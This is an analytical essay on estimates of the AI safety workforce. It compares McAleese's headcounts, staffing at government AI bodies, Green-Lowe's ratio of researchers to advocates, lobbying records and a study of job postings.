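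Most of these organisations would go in the non-technical table. Adding BlueDot's team of seven would almost cancel out the technical lead of 8 that remains after the three training bodies move. But the academics Ben had in mind would mostly go in the technical table, and there could be many more of them. Ben also thought McAleese had missed many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety, and recommended looking through Chinese research institutes. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the academics or the Chinese groups would add. McAleese's tables show how much the balance depends on where one puts a known organisation, but not which side would be larger in a complete count.

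### Newer totals

McAleese's revision was small enough that he kept his rounded figures. A reader asked for a follow-up in 2026, but no later count with a row for each organisation seems to have appeared that year.

In an undated forum comment about how hard it is to get a job in AI safety, Kidd put the field at 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs. That is 1.8 to 3.6 times McAleese's revised total and similar to the "few thousand" people in the 2026 article from 80,000 Hours. Kidd knows the organisations well, having given McAleese data for his count, but mentioned the number only in passing and didn't explain whom it included. If both totals are roughly right for their own definitions, McAleese's tables omit about 900 to 2,900 FTEs, and nobody has published a breakdown of their roles.

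## The reported fivefold growth in non-technical staff after 2022

McAleese's two counts, published three years apart, are the main evidence that non-technical work has grown faster than technical research. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put non-technical staff at about 100 FTEs in 2022, and his first table for 2025 lists 489, almost five times as many. That is growth of about 70% a year, compared with about 27% a year for his technical total, which rose from 300 to 620 over the same period.

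A LessWrong reader who looked at the graphs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* got the opposite impression, that governance was growing more slowly than technical safety even in the last three years. McAleese's data can support either view, depending mostly on how many non-technical people one thinks were already working in 2022.

### The 2022 list

In 2022, McAleese tried to count "researchers", a word he used for anyone working on AI safety. His non-technical category covered research on governance and policy, plus "meta-level" work such as his own post. He listed 12 organisations with a total of 76 FTEs, added 10 for everyone else, and rounded the resulting 86 up to 100. His range was 41 to 203, so by his figures the increase by 2025 could be anywhere from 2.4-fold to 12-fold.

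He warned that this half of the count was less accurate, because technical research is easier to define and he had spent more time on it. He counted 10 FTEs each at CSET, GovAI, OpenAI and DeepMind. He had low confidence in the figures for OpenAI, DeepMind and the "other" row, which together made up 30 of the 86 FTEs.

McAleese's first version had a non-technical total of 93, and a reader called Mauricio argued that about 55 would be more accurate. Mauricio pointed out that two organisations on the list, SERI and BERI, had no full-time non-technical researchers, that CSET didn't focus on AI safety, and that GoodAI's research plan didn't mention policy. McAleese deleted SERI and BERI, moved GoodAI to the technical table and reduced four other entries. These changes removed 40 FTEs, but he added 33 by doubling his figures for OpenAI and DeepMind and including Rethink Priorities, Open Philanthropy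 and the "other" row. He left CSET at 10, although Mauricio had heard that it had well under 10 researchers focused on safety.

Growth would be almost ninefold if measured from Mauricio's 55, but that comparison would be unfair because Mauricio's stricter standard would also shrink the 2025 total. The 2025 table lists 20 FTEs at CSET and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre. Sean, who works at the Leverhulme Centre, thought only about 6 of its 25 were relevant.

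McAleese also changed whom he counted. In 2022 he removed SERI and BERI because they had no researchers. By 2025 he was counting "non-technical AI safety work", including advocacy, and he guessed what fraction of an organisation's staff focused on AI safety rather than how many did research. Some of the increase therefore comes from counting kinds of worker he had previously left out.

### Where the extra 403 FTEs come from

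The 2025 table gives a founding year for each organisation, which makes it possible to divide up the rise from 86 to 489.

| Source of the change | Organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Founded in 2023 or later | 20 | +195 |
| Founded earlier but missing from the 2022 list | 13 | +128 |
| Change at organisations on both lists | 12 | +90 |
| "Other" row, which McAleese dropped | – | −10 |
| Total | 45 | +403 |

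Almost a third of the increase (128 FTEs) comes from organisations that already existed in 2022 but weren't on McAleese's list. The largest are The Future Society (18 FTEs), the AI Objectives Institute (16), the Ada Lovelace Institute (15) and the AI Now Institute (15). The organisations in this group probably hired some people after 2022, but the data don't show how many, and it would be wrong to treat all 128 FTEs as growth.

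The 12 organisations on both lists grew from 76 FTEs to 166, or about 30% a year. Of the 90 additional FTEs, 30 were at GovAI, 16 at Epoch AI and 21 at the Leverhulme Centre, which went from 4 to 25. Using Sean's estimate of 6 for the Centre instead of 25 would lower the overall growth rate to about 25% a year.

Using only the 2025 table to estimate how much of the field is new avoids the problem of missing organisations. The 25 organisations founded before 2023 have 294 FTEs, nearly three times the published total for 2022. If they had all been the same size in 2022, the non-technical side would have grown from 294 to 489 FTEs, or about 18% a year. McAleese makes this assumption in the 2025 graphs.

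The assumption makes hiring look smaller than it was. It gives GovAI 40 FTEs in 2022, whereas McAleese estimated 10 at the time. The founding dates cause a smaller error in the other direction. The table dates the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 5 advocacy FTEs to 2024, so they look like new workers, but they may be existing staff who switched to advocacy.

The same methods can be applied to the technical side, using McAleese's revised table.

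| Method | Non-technical FTEs | Growth per year | Technical FTEs | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 100 to 489 | 70% | 300 to 620 | 27% |
| Organisations named in the 2022 list | 76 to 166 | 30% | 197 to 223 | 4% |
| New organisations only | 294 to 489 | 18% | 386 to 604 | 16% |
| New organisations only, without government bodies | 294 to 404 | 11% | 386 to 554 | 13% |

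If only new organisations count as growth, technical and non-technical staff grew at almost the same rate, and technical staff grew slightly faster once government bodies are excluded. This explains the LessWrong reader's impression. Among organisations on the 2022 list, non-technical staff grew much faster. But that comparison counts technical groups that closed or dropped off the list as having shrunk to zero, and several of the other changes look like corrections. For example, McAleese cut CHAI from 25 technical FTEs to 10, although Ben, who works there, put it at about 18.

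A reasonable middle estimate would add the 13 missing organisations to the 2022 count. If they grew at the same rate as the 12 that McAleese listed, they had about 59 FTEs in 2022, which brings the non-technical total to about 135. That total would then have grown 3.6-fold by 2025, or about 54% a year. Without government bodies, it would have tripled. This is a rough guess, since nobody knows how fast the 13 organisations grew, but it is based on more of the evidence than the estimates of 70% and 18%.

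McAleese's own figure for non-technical growth is about 30% a year, based on a straight line fitted to 2010 to 2025. This is a little odd, because a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. He also saw growth speed up around 2023. In his table, organisations founded in 2022 have 41 FTEs, those founded in 2023 have 88, and those founded in 2024 have 96. Without government bodies the figures are 41, 53 and 46, so most of the acceleration came from governments.

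### Three government bodies

Three government bodies account for 85 of the 195 FTEs at new organisations: the European AI Office (50), the non-technical side of the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI (25), and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (10). Official sources give much larger figures for the first two.

The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 to help carry out the EU's AI Act. Euronews (2024) reported a plan for about 100 staff. A year after the launch, the team had more than 100 experts according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, about twice as many as McAleese counted that September. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page later put the team at more than 125, including technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrative assistants. In 2026 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that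 the Office had more than 140 staff, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

The Office has grown despite difficulty recruiting. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds and planned to add 35 people by the end of the year. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) says the Office expects to add about 40 enforcement staff in 2027 if the budget allows.

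These jobs cover several kinds of work within a single enforcement team. The technology specialists would test AI models and investigate possible violations. Legal officers would also work on investigations and help draft guidelines, while paralegals would manage case files and deadlines. Operations specialists would track communication with AI companies, prepare briefings and organise meetings. McAleese put all 50 of the Office's FTEs under "governance", but a count by task would put some of them under technical work and others under operations.

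AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. AISI's *About* page now lists more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advertisement that closed in April 2026, put its total staff at around 250, but a later advertisement for AISI's director put it at about 200. The institute may have shrunk, or the advertisements may have counted different people.

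Either figure is far above the 75 FTEs in McAleese's two tables. With just over 100 technical staff, AISI would have up to about 100 or 150 people in other roles, compared with the 25 he counts. Many of them probably work in operations. The deputy director's team covers recruitment, human resources, finance, facilities, internal software and security engineering. Even this team is hard to classify, because a security engineer has a technical job but doesn't necessarily do safety research.

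The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller, and its official page doesn't give a headcount. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) described it as "tiny", with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At $250,000 per person, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people at most. The centre has also lost staff and has no permanent director, so McAleese's figure of 10 could still be about right.

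It is less clear that those 10 belong in the non-technical table. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists testing AI systems among the centre's main tasks, and NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, has advertised for an AI research scientist there. McAleese put AISI's testers in his technical table, and CAISSI's testers do similar work.

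| Body | McAleese, 2025 | Latest published staffing | Known mix of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | 50 non-technical | More than 140 | More than 40 in the AI safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 technical, 25 non-technical | About 200 to 250 | More than 100 technical; the rest in policy, operations and strategy |
| US centre (CAISSI) | 10 non-technical | No published figure | Testing, standards and international work |

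Government hiring is the best-supported part of the growth since 2022. Neither the AI Office nor AISI existed at the start of 2023, and they now employ roughly 340 to 390 people, compared with 125 in McAleese's tables. The higher figures come from the employers themselves, although most date from a few months after his count. They show that governments hired more people than he recorded, but a large share of the new staff are technical, so the figures are better evidence that the whole field grew than that it became less technical.

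### Whether civil servants should count

The case for counting these officials is that many of them do the work that others in the field are trying to bring about. Governance researchers propose rules for AI companies, advocates persuade legislators to adopt them, and someone then has to enforce them. The AI Office can request information from companies, order them to correct problems and fine them. AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by 2026, according to its parent department, DSIT. Hilton counted work by its connection to existential risk, regardless of employer, so testing a model for dangerous abilities would easily qualify.

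Leaving officials out would also drop people from the count when they moved into government. Jade Leung, who led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, would have stopped counting as an AI safety worker when she joined the institute. AISI competes for the same people as the rest of the field. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI asked the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help recruiting them in 2024.

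Limited power seems a weak reason to exclude AISI's staff, though some object that its officials have too little to count as enforcers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. But the nonprofit METR has no legal power over companies either, and McAleese counts 31 FTEs there.

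A better objection is that many officials at these bodies work on something other than AI safety. The AI Office has separate units for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good", and part of its job is to encourage European businesses to use AI. European Business Review similarly complained that the Office's staff figure covered much more than the AI Act. If only the AI safety unit counted, the Office would have a little over 40 relevant staff, fewer than McAleese's 50. Including the unit for regulation and compliance would raise the figure, but the Commission hasn't published that unit's size.

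The objection is strongest for the American centre. Slides from NIST (2026) list the spread of AI through the American economy and competition with China among the centre's focus areas in March 2026. The centre is also supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An official who argues against another country's AI rules might well be working against an advocate whom McAleese counts in the same table.

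New government bodies also don't always mean new workers. The original plan for the AI Office was to hire 80 people from elsewhere and transfer 20 from within the Commission. If those 20 already worked on AI policy, transferring them did not increase the number of people in the field.

If enforcement staff count as working on AI safety, it is also hard to decide who else should count. The AI Office investigates some cases jointly with national authorities, whose inspectors do similar work but don't appear in McAleese's tables. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that 10 other countries, including France and Japan, have set up organisations like AISI, and the tables have no row for the French or Japanese ones either.

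McAleese's non-technical total for 2025 would be 404 without the three bodies, and could be as high as 700 with all of the AI Office's current staff and everyone at AISI outside its technical teams. Counting by task seems most defensible. It would include people who test advanced models or enforce rules on them, along with their support staff, and exclude people who promote the use of AI. This would require figures for each team, and only those for the AI Office's safety unit and AISI's technical staff come close. Until there are better figures, anyone citing growth in non-technical staff should give it both with and without government staff.

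### Advocates, trainers and company policy teams

The evidence for growth outside government is weaker because it consists mainly of McAleese's estimates. Advocacy is the most convincing case. The only organisation on his 2022 list that he later labelled "advocacy" was the Future of Life Institute, with 4 FTEs. In 2025 he counted 79 FTEs at nine advocacy organisations. Of these, 46 worked at groups he listed as founded in 2023 or later, including 20 at Pause AI and 10 at ControlAI.

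Both were new groups, so they must have added people after 2022, but the number is less certain because McAleese's figures are round and he didn't separate paid staff from volunteers. A mistake of 10 FTEs at Pause AI would change the total for new advocacy groups by more than a fifth. Of the other 33 advocacy FTEs, 23 are at The Future Society and the Center for AI Safety, which both existed in 2022. He left both off his non-technical list at the time, although he included the Center for AI Safety in his technical table. It is therefore fairly safe to say that advocacy grew, but not that it grew from 4 people to 79.

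Training organisations also grew, but their growth hardly affects McAleese's non-technical total. A reader of the 2022 post recalled that MATS had about 31 fellows that summer, compared with more than 100 in a typical cohort now. A programme three times as large presumably needs more staff, but McAleese put MATS in his technical table and left BlueDot out of both the technical and non-technical tables.

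His tables show no growth in the policy teams at AI companies, listing 10 non-technical FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind in both 2022 and 2025. He probably kept his old estimates. He had originally given each company 5, and changed OpenAI's figure to 10 after a reader told him that it had more than 5. His range for each company was 1 to 20, so the real teams could have grown a lot or shrunk while staying within it. The tables also list no policy team at Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, and this makes it even harder to tell what happened.

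### Google Scholar profiles

McAleese also looked for a sign of growth that didn't depend on his lists of organisations. Researchers with a profile on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, can add a few labels for their interests. He found about 45 profiles labelled "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. That is nearly seven times as many, or growth of about 88% a year, which is faster than the growth in his headcount.

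The increase is good evidence that more researchers want to be known for work on AI governance, but it doesn't show how many are new to the subject. A law professor who had studied technology regulation for 20 years could add the label quickly, and had more reason to do so after ChatGPT made AI a major political issue. The label also covers topics such as privacy, copyright and hiring software, which McAleese's definition of AI safety would mostly exclude. It doesn't measure hours either, so a professor who writes one article a year on AI governance counts the same as a full-time researcher at GovAI.

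Many of the workers in the 2025 table would never appear in this data, because lobbyists, campaigners and operations staff rarely have a Google Scholar profile and most officials who enforce the AI Act do not need one. The profiles therefore measure governance research and are a poor check on the growth of non-technical work as a whole.

They may be more useful for finding people McAleese missed. In 2022 about 8 of the 45 researchers worked outside the organisations on his list, and he based his "other" row of 10 mainly on them. If the same share of the 300 did so in 2025, there would be more than 50 of them. His 2025 table has no "other" row, so it would leave them all out. Some would not meet his requirement of working full-time on existential risk, but the number who did could easily exceed the 10 he allowed for in 2022.

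## Researchers and advocates in US AI governance: the 2025 count by Jason Green-Lowe

In his essay series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe counted 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates in American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. Some people cite this ratio as a sign that the field has the wrong mix of people. Green-Lowe had an interest in the result. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) when he published it, the series argues for more spending on direct political advocacy, and its first essay was partly an appeal for donations to CAIP.

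### How Green-Lowe counted

Green-Lowe, who had worked in the field for three years, listed the organisations he knew. He then spent a few hours going through their websites and some LinkedIn profiles. He classified most people by job title, counting a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He split managers' time according to what their staff did, or half and half if necessary. He divided operations and fundraising staff in proportion to their organisation's mix of research and advocacy.

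The rule for support staff can change the ratio of researchers to advocates. Suppose a research institute has 8 researchers and 4 operations staff, while an advocacy group has 4 advocates who do their own paperwork. There are 2 researchers for each advocate, but Green-Lowe's rule would count the operations staff as researchers, making the ratio 12 to 4, or 3 to 1. He didn't publish a separate figure for support staff, so readers can't subtract them from his totals.

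Green-Lowe left out technical alignment researchers and everyone at organisations that focus on field-building, recruiting, fundraising or conferences. He also left out government employees, because they aren't supposed to advocate for particular policies. He excluded professors without a link to a policy or advocacy group, most students, and anyone who seemed to oppose AI governance altogether. He usually judged whether someone worked on "US" issues by where their employer was based.

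Green-Lowe has not published the list of names because some of the organisations present themselves as mainstream think tanks, and he feared that an argument about exposing them would distract from his main point. Readers with a particular concern can ask to see the list, but those he doesn't know must first talk to him by video call. He points out that anyone could build a similar list from public information. However, they would have to guess which organisations he included, and he decided who worked on AI governance by "snap judgment". Without the list, readers can't reclassify organisations as they can in McAleese's tables. They can only add groups that Green-Lowe says he left out.

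### How far the ratio moves

Green-Lowe was confident that the true ratio, by his method, was between 3 and 4. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add CAIP's 10 staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add both | 224.5 | 65.75 | 3.4 |
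| Add 44 researchers at two British organisations | 246.5 | 55.75 | 4.4 |
| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, at half effectiveness | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |
| Researchers spend 20% of their time on advocacy, at full effectiveness | 162 | 96.25 | 1.7 |

Green-Lowe excluded Epoch AI because it mostly forecasts AI capabilities and doesn't study how to govern them, though including it would have helped his case. He excluded his own staff at CAIP because most of the field's large donors had declined to fund it and he expected everyone there to need new jobs soon. Counting all 10 as advocates is probably too generous. Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, lists only three people on CAIP's lobbying team in mid-2025, and at least one other employee mainly wrote reports. If the other seven all counted as researchers, the ratio would be almost the same as the published one.

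He thought his method understated the imbalance, because many researchers in Britain do work relevant to American policy. The 44 British researchers in the table are at GovAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk. He also mentioned 20 at Apollo Research, but Apollo is best known for testing AI models, and he excluded technical work elsewhere. Adding British researchers without British advocates is also a little unfair. Green-Lowe knew of no similarly large group of British advocates lobbying the American government, but ControlAI, which began its lobbying in Britain, now reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff.

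The last two rows matter most. Green-Lowe accepted that some researchers present their findings to officials, and he made the 10% adjustment himself. He discounted their effectiveness because people who advocate occasionally get less practice, may lack an office near Congress, and can't justify paying for expensive directories of congressional staff. He also suspected that many researchers overestimate their influence, and suggested they ask themselves which officials they had spoken to that month and whether any had promised to do something differently.

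The 20% in the last row is an assumption, because nobody has measured how researchers divide their time. The row shows that the ratio depends more on how people with research titles spend their time than on whether the count includes Epoch or CAIP. A former CAIP employee, writing after the organisation closed, thought 5 to 1 was more realistic than 3 to 1 but gave no calculation. The same writer argued that a report can be part of advocacy if colleagues take it to officials. That definition would count some people with research titles as advocates and lower the ratio.

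### From the ratio to a shortage

Green-Lowe argues that support work is worthwhile only when there are enough people to support. If 1,000 builders have a year to put up houses on a large plot, it makes sense for one of them to be a full-time surveyor. It doesn't make sense if there are only two builders, because the surveyor would help just one other person. He concludes that a field should almost always have more people in central work than in work that supports it. He treats advocacy as central because he thinks that changing AI companies' incentives requires political effort more than new knowledge.

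A simple formula makes the reasoning easier to check. Suppose each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective. If A is the number of advocates and R the number of researchers, then

total effect = A × (1 + 0.01 × R)

Green-Lowe's figures give a total of about 169, where 1 is the effect of one advocate with no research to draw on. Moving 50 researchers into advocacy would raise the total to 267. The best split of the same 258 people would be 179 advocates and 79 researchers, for a total of 321. If each researcher added 5% instead of 1%, the best number of researchers would rise to 119. In this formula, the best number of researchers is never more than half the staff, however much each one adds.

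That result depends on each new advocate being as useful as the last. If advocates soon began repeating one another, four times as many might achieve only twice as much. In that case, one would replace A with its square root, and the best division would be about 119 advocates and 139 researchers. The best share for research could be as high as two thirds of the staff, or 2 researchers per advocate. The actual ratio would still look too high, but having more researchers than advocates would no longer in itself indicate a problem.

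Green-Lowe thinks Washington is far from this point. In February 2025 his team met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't just look inside a large language model and read how it works. Two months later, the director of a congressional district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. CAIP held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, fewer than one for each of the 535 voting members. But he estimates that the average staff member can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. If that time is fixed, a new advocate's meetings may mostly replace an existing advocate's. The former CAIP employee said some funders worry about this, but thought one good meeting tends to make an office more willing to hold another.

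### What the headcount can't settle

The most important question is whether advocacy is the central activity, and counting staff can't answer it. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows which laws would reduce the risk could treat research as central and see a ratio of 3.6 to 1 as healthy. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy took roughly that view in 2021, when he saw no consensus on how to respond to advanced AI. By 2023 he tentatively supported several policies. Green-Lowe argued that by 2025 there was no reason to remain tentative about basic measures, such as making companies consult an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars.

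Green-Lowe's own account of which work is central is more complicated than the ratio. He ranks activities by how many steps they are from changing companies' incentives:

| Steps away | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0 | Passing and enforcing laws |
| 1 | Persuading officials |
| 2 | Drafting specific laws, or polling and background research for advocates |
| 3 | Commenting on proposals or suggesting new ones |
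| 4 | Theory, overviews and predictions |

By this ranking, advocates are support workers too, because they help legislators and regulators. Green-Lowe wants perhaps 10% to 20% of people in AI governance to do drafting and similar work. That would be 26 to 52 of his 258, but he doesn't report how many of the 202.5 researchers already do it. His complaint is mainly about work three or four steps away, such as the RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Counting the people who do that work would test his argument better than counting everyone with a research title.

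Green-Lowe also assumes that governance research is useful mainly because it helps advocates. Some researchers advise officials directly or take jobs in government. Research also lasts longer than surveying, since a paper written today could help advocates hired later. Green-Lowe accepts a version of this point when he writes that the field was right to concentrate on research a decade ago. He thinks it now has a large stock of policy ideas that nobody has taken to Congress. If so, using those ideas is more urgent than adding to them. This seems to me the better half of his case because it doesn't depend on the ratio.

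Moving people from research to advocacy is also difficult in practice. Green-Lowe would accept a few months of retraining and some weak performances at first. The former CAIP employee wrote that most AI safety advocates have more than ten years of experience, and that some people see a lack of trusted, skilled advocates as a bigger obstacle than money. If those people are right, advocacy does have a shortage, but retrained researchers would do little to relieve it.

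### Backfire, weak feedback and unfinished research

Many funders prefer research to advocacy because failed advocacy can do lasting harm, while a failed research project usually wastes only money. As an example, a LessWrong reader told Green-Lowe that when advocates persuaded the Biden administration to adopt some of their ideas, this alone turned many Republicans who had been fairly neutral against the subject. Green-Lowe replied that the opposition was weak and that advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. He also argued that waiting wouldn't prevent opposition, since Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 and would notice any serious bill.

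Advocates can also get a flawed law passed, and Congress rarely repeals a law completely. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) describes draft bills that would license independent organisations to evaluate AI models. Some of the proposed conditions, such as a requirement to be for-profit, could exclude nonprofits like METR. ethanelasky argues that AI safety researchers in California pay too little attention to Washington, which supports Green-Lowe's position. But someone also has to find such clauses in the drafts, and many of the people who can do that probably have research titles.

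Weak feedback makes it hard to tell good advocacy from bad. The former CAIP employee wrote that "we don't really know" what impact the organisation had. Three congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills, and it publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, but nobody can say what would have happened without it. ControlAI has a clearer record in Britain because parliamentarians' signatures are easy to count, though they are still some distance from a law. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, it reported 125 signatures by May 2026 on a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Two debates in the House of Lords followed.

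### Political will as the bottleneck

The 2026 essay that calls political will the bottleneck builds a broader case on Green-Lowe's ratio. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The author argues that companies and governments already know of many useful safety measures but don't adopt them. For example, people have recommended for years that synthetic DNA orders be screened, but the United States still doesn't require it. The author believes such measures go unadopted because most of the 100 to 1,000 people who matter have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

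Some of the evidence is fairly good. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that fewer than 1% discussed existential risk. A reader pointed out that about 7% raised loss of control or something similar, and the author added this to the essay. About 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. That is a small minority, but the rapid increase suggests that existing advocates, or events, were already having an effect.

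Green-Lowe roughly judges that there should be one advocate per researcher, or perhaps even three. By his totals, 73 researchers would have to switch to advocacy to reach 1 to 1, and 138 to reach three advocates per researcher. He also estimates that only about a fifth of McAleese's roughly 500 non-technical workers are advocates. That is close to the 22% in his own US count, but McAleese's worldwide table lists 16% under "advocacy".

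The essay uses estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, to show what political will could achieve. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries no harder than it does now. An earlier figure for a world with a strong international agreement was 7%, but he told Green-Lowe that he now expected a much smaller reduction in risk. The revised figure is about 19%. Even this reduction would be an enormous benefit. But the estimates compare two very different worlds, and are little help in judging how far one more advocate would move the first towards the second.

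Readers and other writers have raised several objections:

- One reader doubted that current best practices would be enough, even if everyone adopted them. The same reader thought that a good number of researchers below the top tier should move into advocacy if they could do it well. The author replied that adopting the practices is how people would find out whether they work.
- Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, fears that governments will act too early and lock in bad rules. The author attributes the disagreement mostly to Ball's lower estimate of the risk.
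- Richard Ngo has argued that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can make things worse, for instance by encouraging people to start new AI companies. The author agrees in part, but says that advocates now have specific requests to make.
- Others expect a serious accident or a striking demonstration to change minds faster than meetings could. The author answers that officials will miss the significance of such an event unless someone has prepared them for it.

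Green-Lowe's essay cites a study in which ten minutes of careful doorstep discussion shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that advocates must repeat their message many times, so the field needs more of them. A sceptic could instead conclude that each advocate achieves very little. The study involved ordinary voters, so neither conclusion easily applies to a minister's adviser.

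### Advocates and lobbyists since the count

CAIP closed within months of Green-Lowe's count because it ran out of money. The former employee blamed funders' high standards for advocacy and their preference for research, but also blamed CAIP for hiring too quickly, putting some staff in jobs that didn't suit them, and losing two founding members early. Green-Lowe had already excluded his staff from the published ratio, so the closure didn't change it, though it removed the best reason for using 3.1 instead of 3.6.

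Nobody seems to have repeated the count since, so the best recent evidence comes from lobbying records. The AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names seven lobbyists, including two former members of Congress. The subjects they raised included "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, had spent $2.81 million on lobbying since April 2024, according to Legis1, and hired a fourth outside firm in January 2026. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists a much smaller total for Encode AI, $90,000 across three filings.

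Adding up the names in such records would not give a number comparable to 55.75. A lobbyist at an outside firm may spend a few hours a month on AI safety and the rest on other clients. The same person can also appear twice. Clay White, for example, is one of the AI Policy Network's seven lobbyists and also the contact for Skyline Capitol, an outside firm that lists the network as its client in its registration with the Clerk of the House of Representatives. A communications director would count as an advocate under Green-Lowe's rules but would probably never register as a lobbyist. Federal records also omit work in the states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode AI and the Secure AI Project registered lobbyists in Utah and Tennessee.

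The records do give a rough upper limit. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. They also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, since many lobbyists have several clients. Of 6,110 pairings, 1,094 (18%) involved clients outside business, such as unions, universities and advocacy groups. Lobbyists for AI safety groups must be a small part of that 18%.

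Advocates also face many more opponents. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) counts 324 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, compared with the AI Policy Network's seven. Many of the 324 presumably spend most of their time on matters such as privacy, copyright and tax. Still, the number of opponents is more relevant to whether advocates are scarce than the number of researchers, because hiring or dismissing researchers wouldn't change how outnumbered advocates are.

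Advocacy may have grown considerably since 2025 without adding many people to a count like Green-Lowe's, because a campaign committee can spend millions on advertising with a handful of staff. Curi (2026) reported on the rise in election spending in October, in *AI safety money floods into political races*. After the November midterms, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) put spending by AI safety and populist political committees at $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million from committees on the "tech right", which oppose most regulation. The former CAIP employee had estimated in 2025 that direct advocacy received about $20 million a year. That estimate and the $44.4 million cover different things, and some of the populist money had little to do with catastrophic risk.

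## Counting vacancies: 3,654 job postings from 2023 to 2026

Headcounts cover people who already have jobs, so they give little sign of whom employers still want to hire. Job postings show this more directly. For *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. They came from 540 organisations, most of which she had never heard of. Zurek, then a field-building fellow, found that most existing knowledge about which workers the field needed was scattered or in unpublished documents.

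Zurek counted how often each of the board's skill tags occurred. A posting can have several.

| Tag | Share of postings | Number of postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 1,571 |
| Policy | 24.4% | 890 |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 758 |
| Operations | 19.2% | 702 |
| Information security | 18.7% | 683 |
| Management | 14% | 512 |
| Strategy (since June 2024 only) | 12.2% | 298 |
| Outreach | 6.9% | 253 |
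| Other | 4.8% | 176 |
| Data | 2.3% | 83 |
| Legal | 1.2% | 44 |
| Finance | 1.2% | 43 |

The postings carry about 6,000 tags, or 1.6 each, so research appears on 43% of postings but makes up only 26% of tags. Many of these research jobs also involve something else, so neither figure is the share of new hires who will be researchers.

### Advertised jobs and people in post

The number of postings depends on how often people leave and how fast an organisation grows, as well as on its size:

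new postings per year = staff × share who leave each year + new positions

Suppose an institute has 10 researchers and 4 operations staff, and each year 10% of the researchers and 50% of the operations staff leave. If it hires only to replace them, it will advertise one research job and two operations jobs a year. Someone who saw only the advertisements might think it employed twice as many operations staff as researchers.

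Job postings reflect an organisation's growth as well as its size, so they can diverge widely from headcount. Britain's AISI grew from almost nothing during the period and accounts for 215 of the postings, about as many as its entire staff of 200 to 250. An older organisation of the same size might have advertised a quarter as many jobs.

Postings don't match hires exactly either, because an employer may advertise one job twice or recruit several people through one advertisement. Zurek couldn't check how often this happened but thought it unlikely to affect the results much. It could still distort the comparison between roles if, for example, companies use one open advertisement for many researchers but a separate one for each operations job. Eurostat's *WIH* page describes how the EU's statistics office merges duplicate advertisements, but merging them wouldn't show how many people each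 one was meant to recruit.

Some of the jobs would also fall outside a count like Hilton's, which left out trainees. 80,000 Hours lists jobs that build skills and connections for later work, including early-career fellowships, as well as jobs that contribute directly to solving a problem.

### What different employers advertise for

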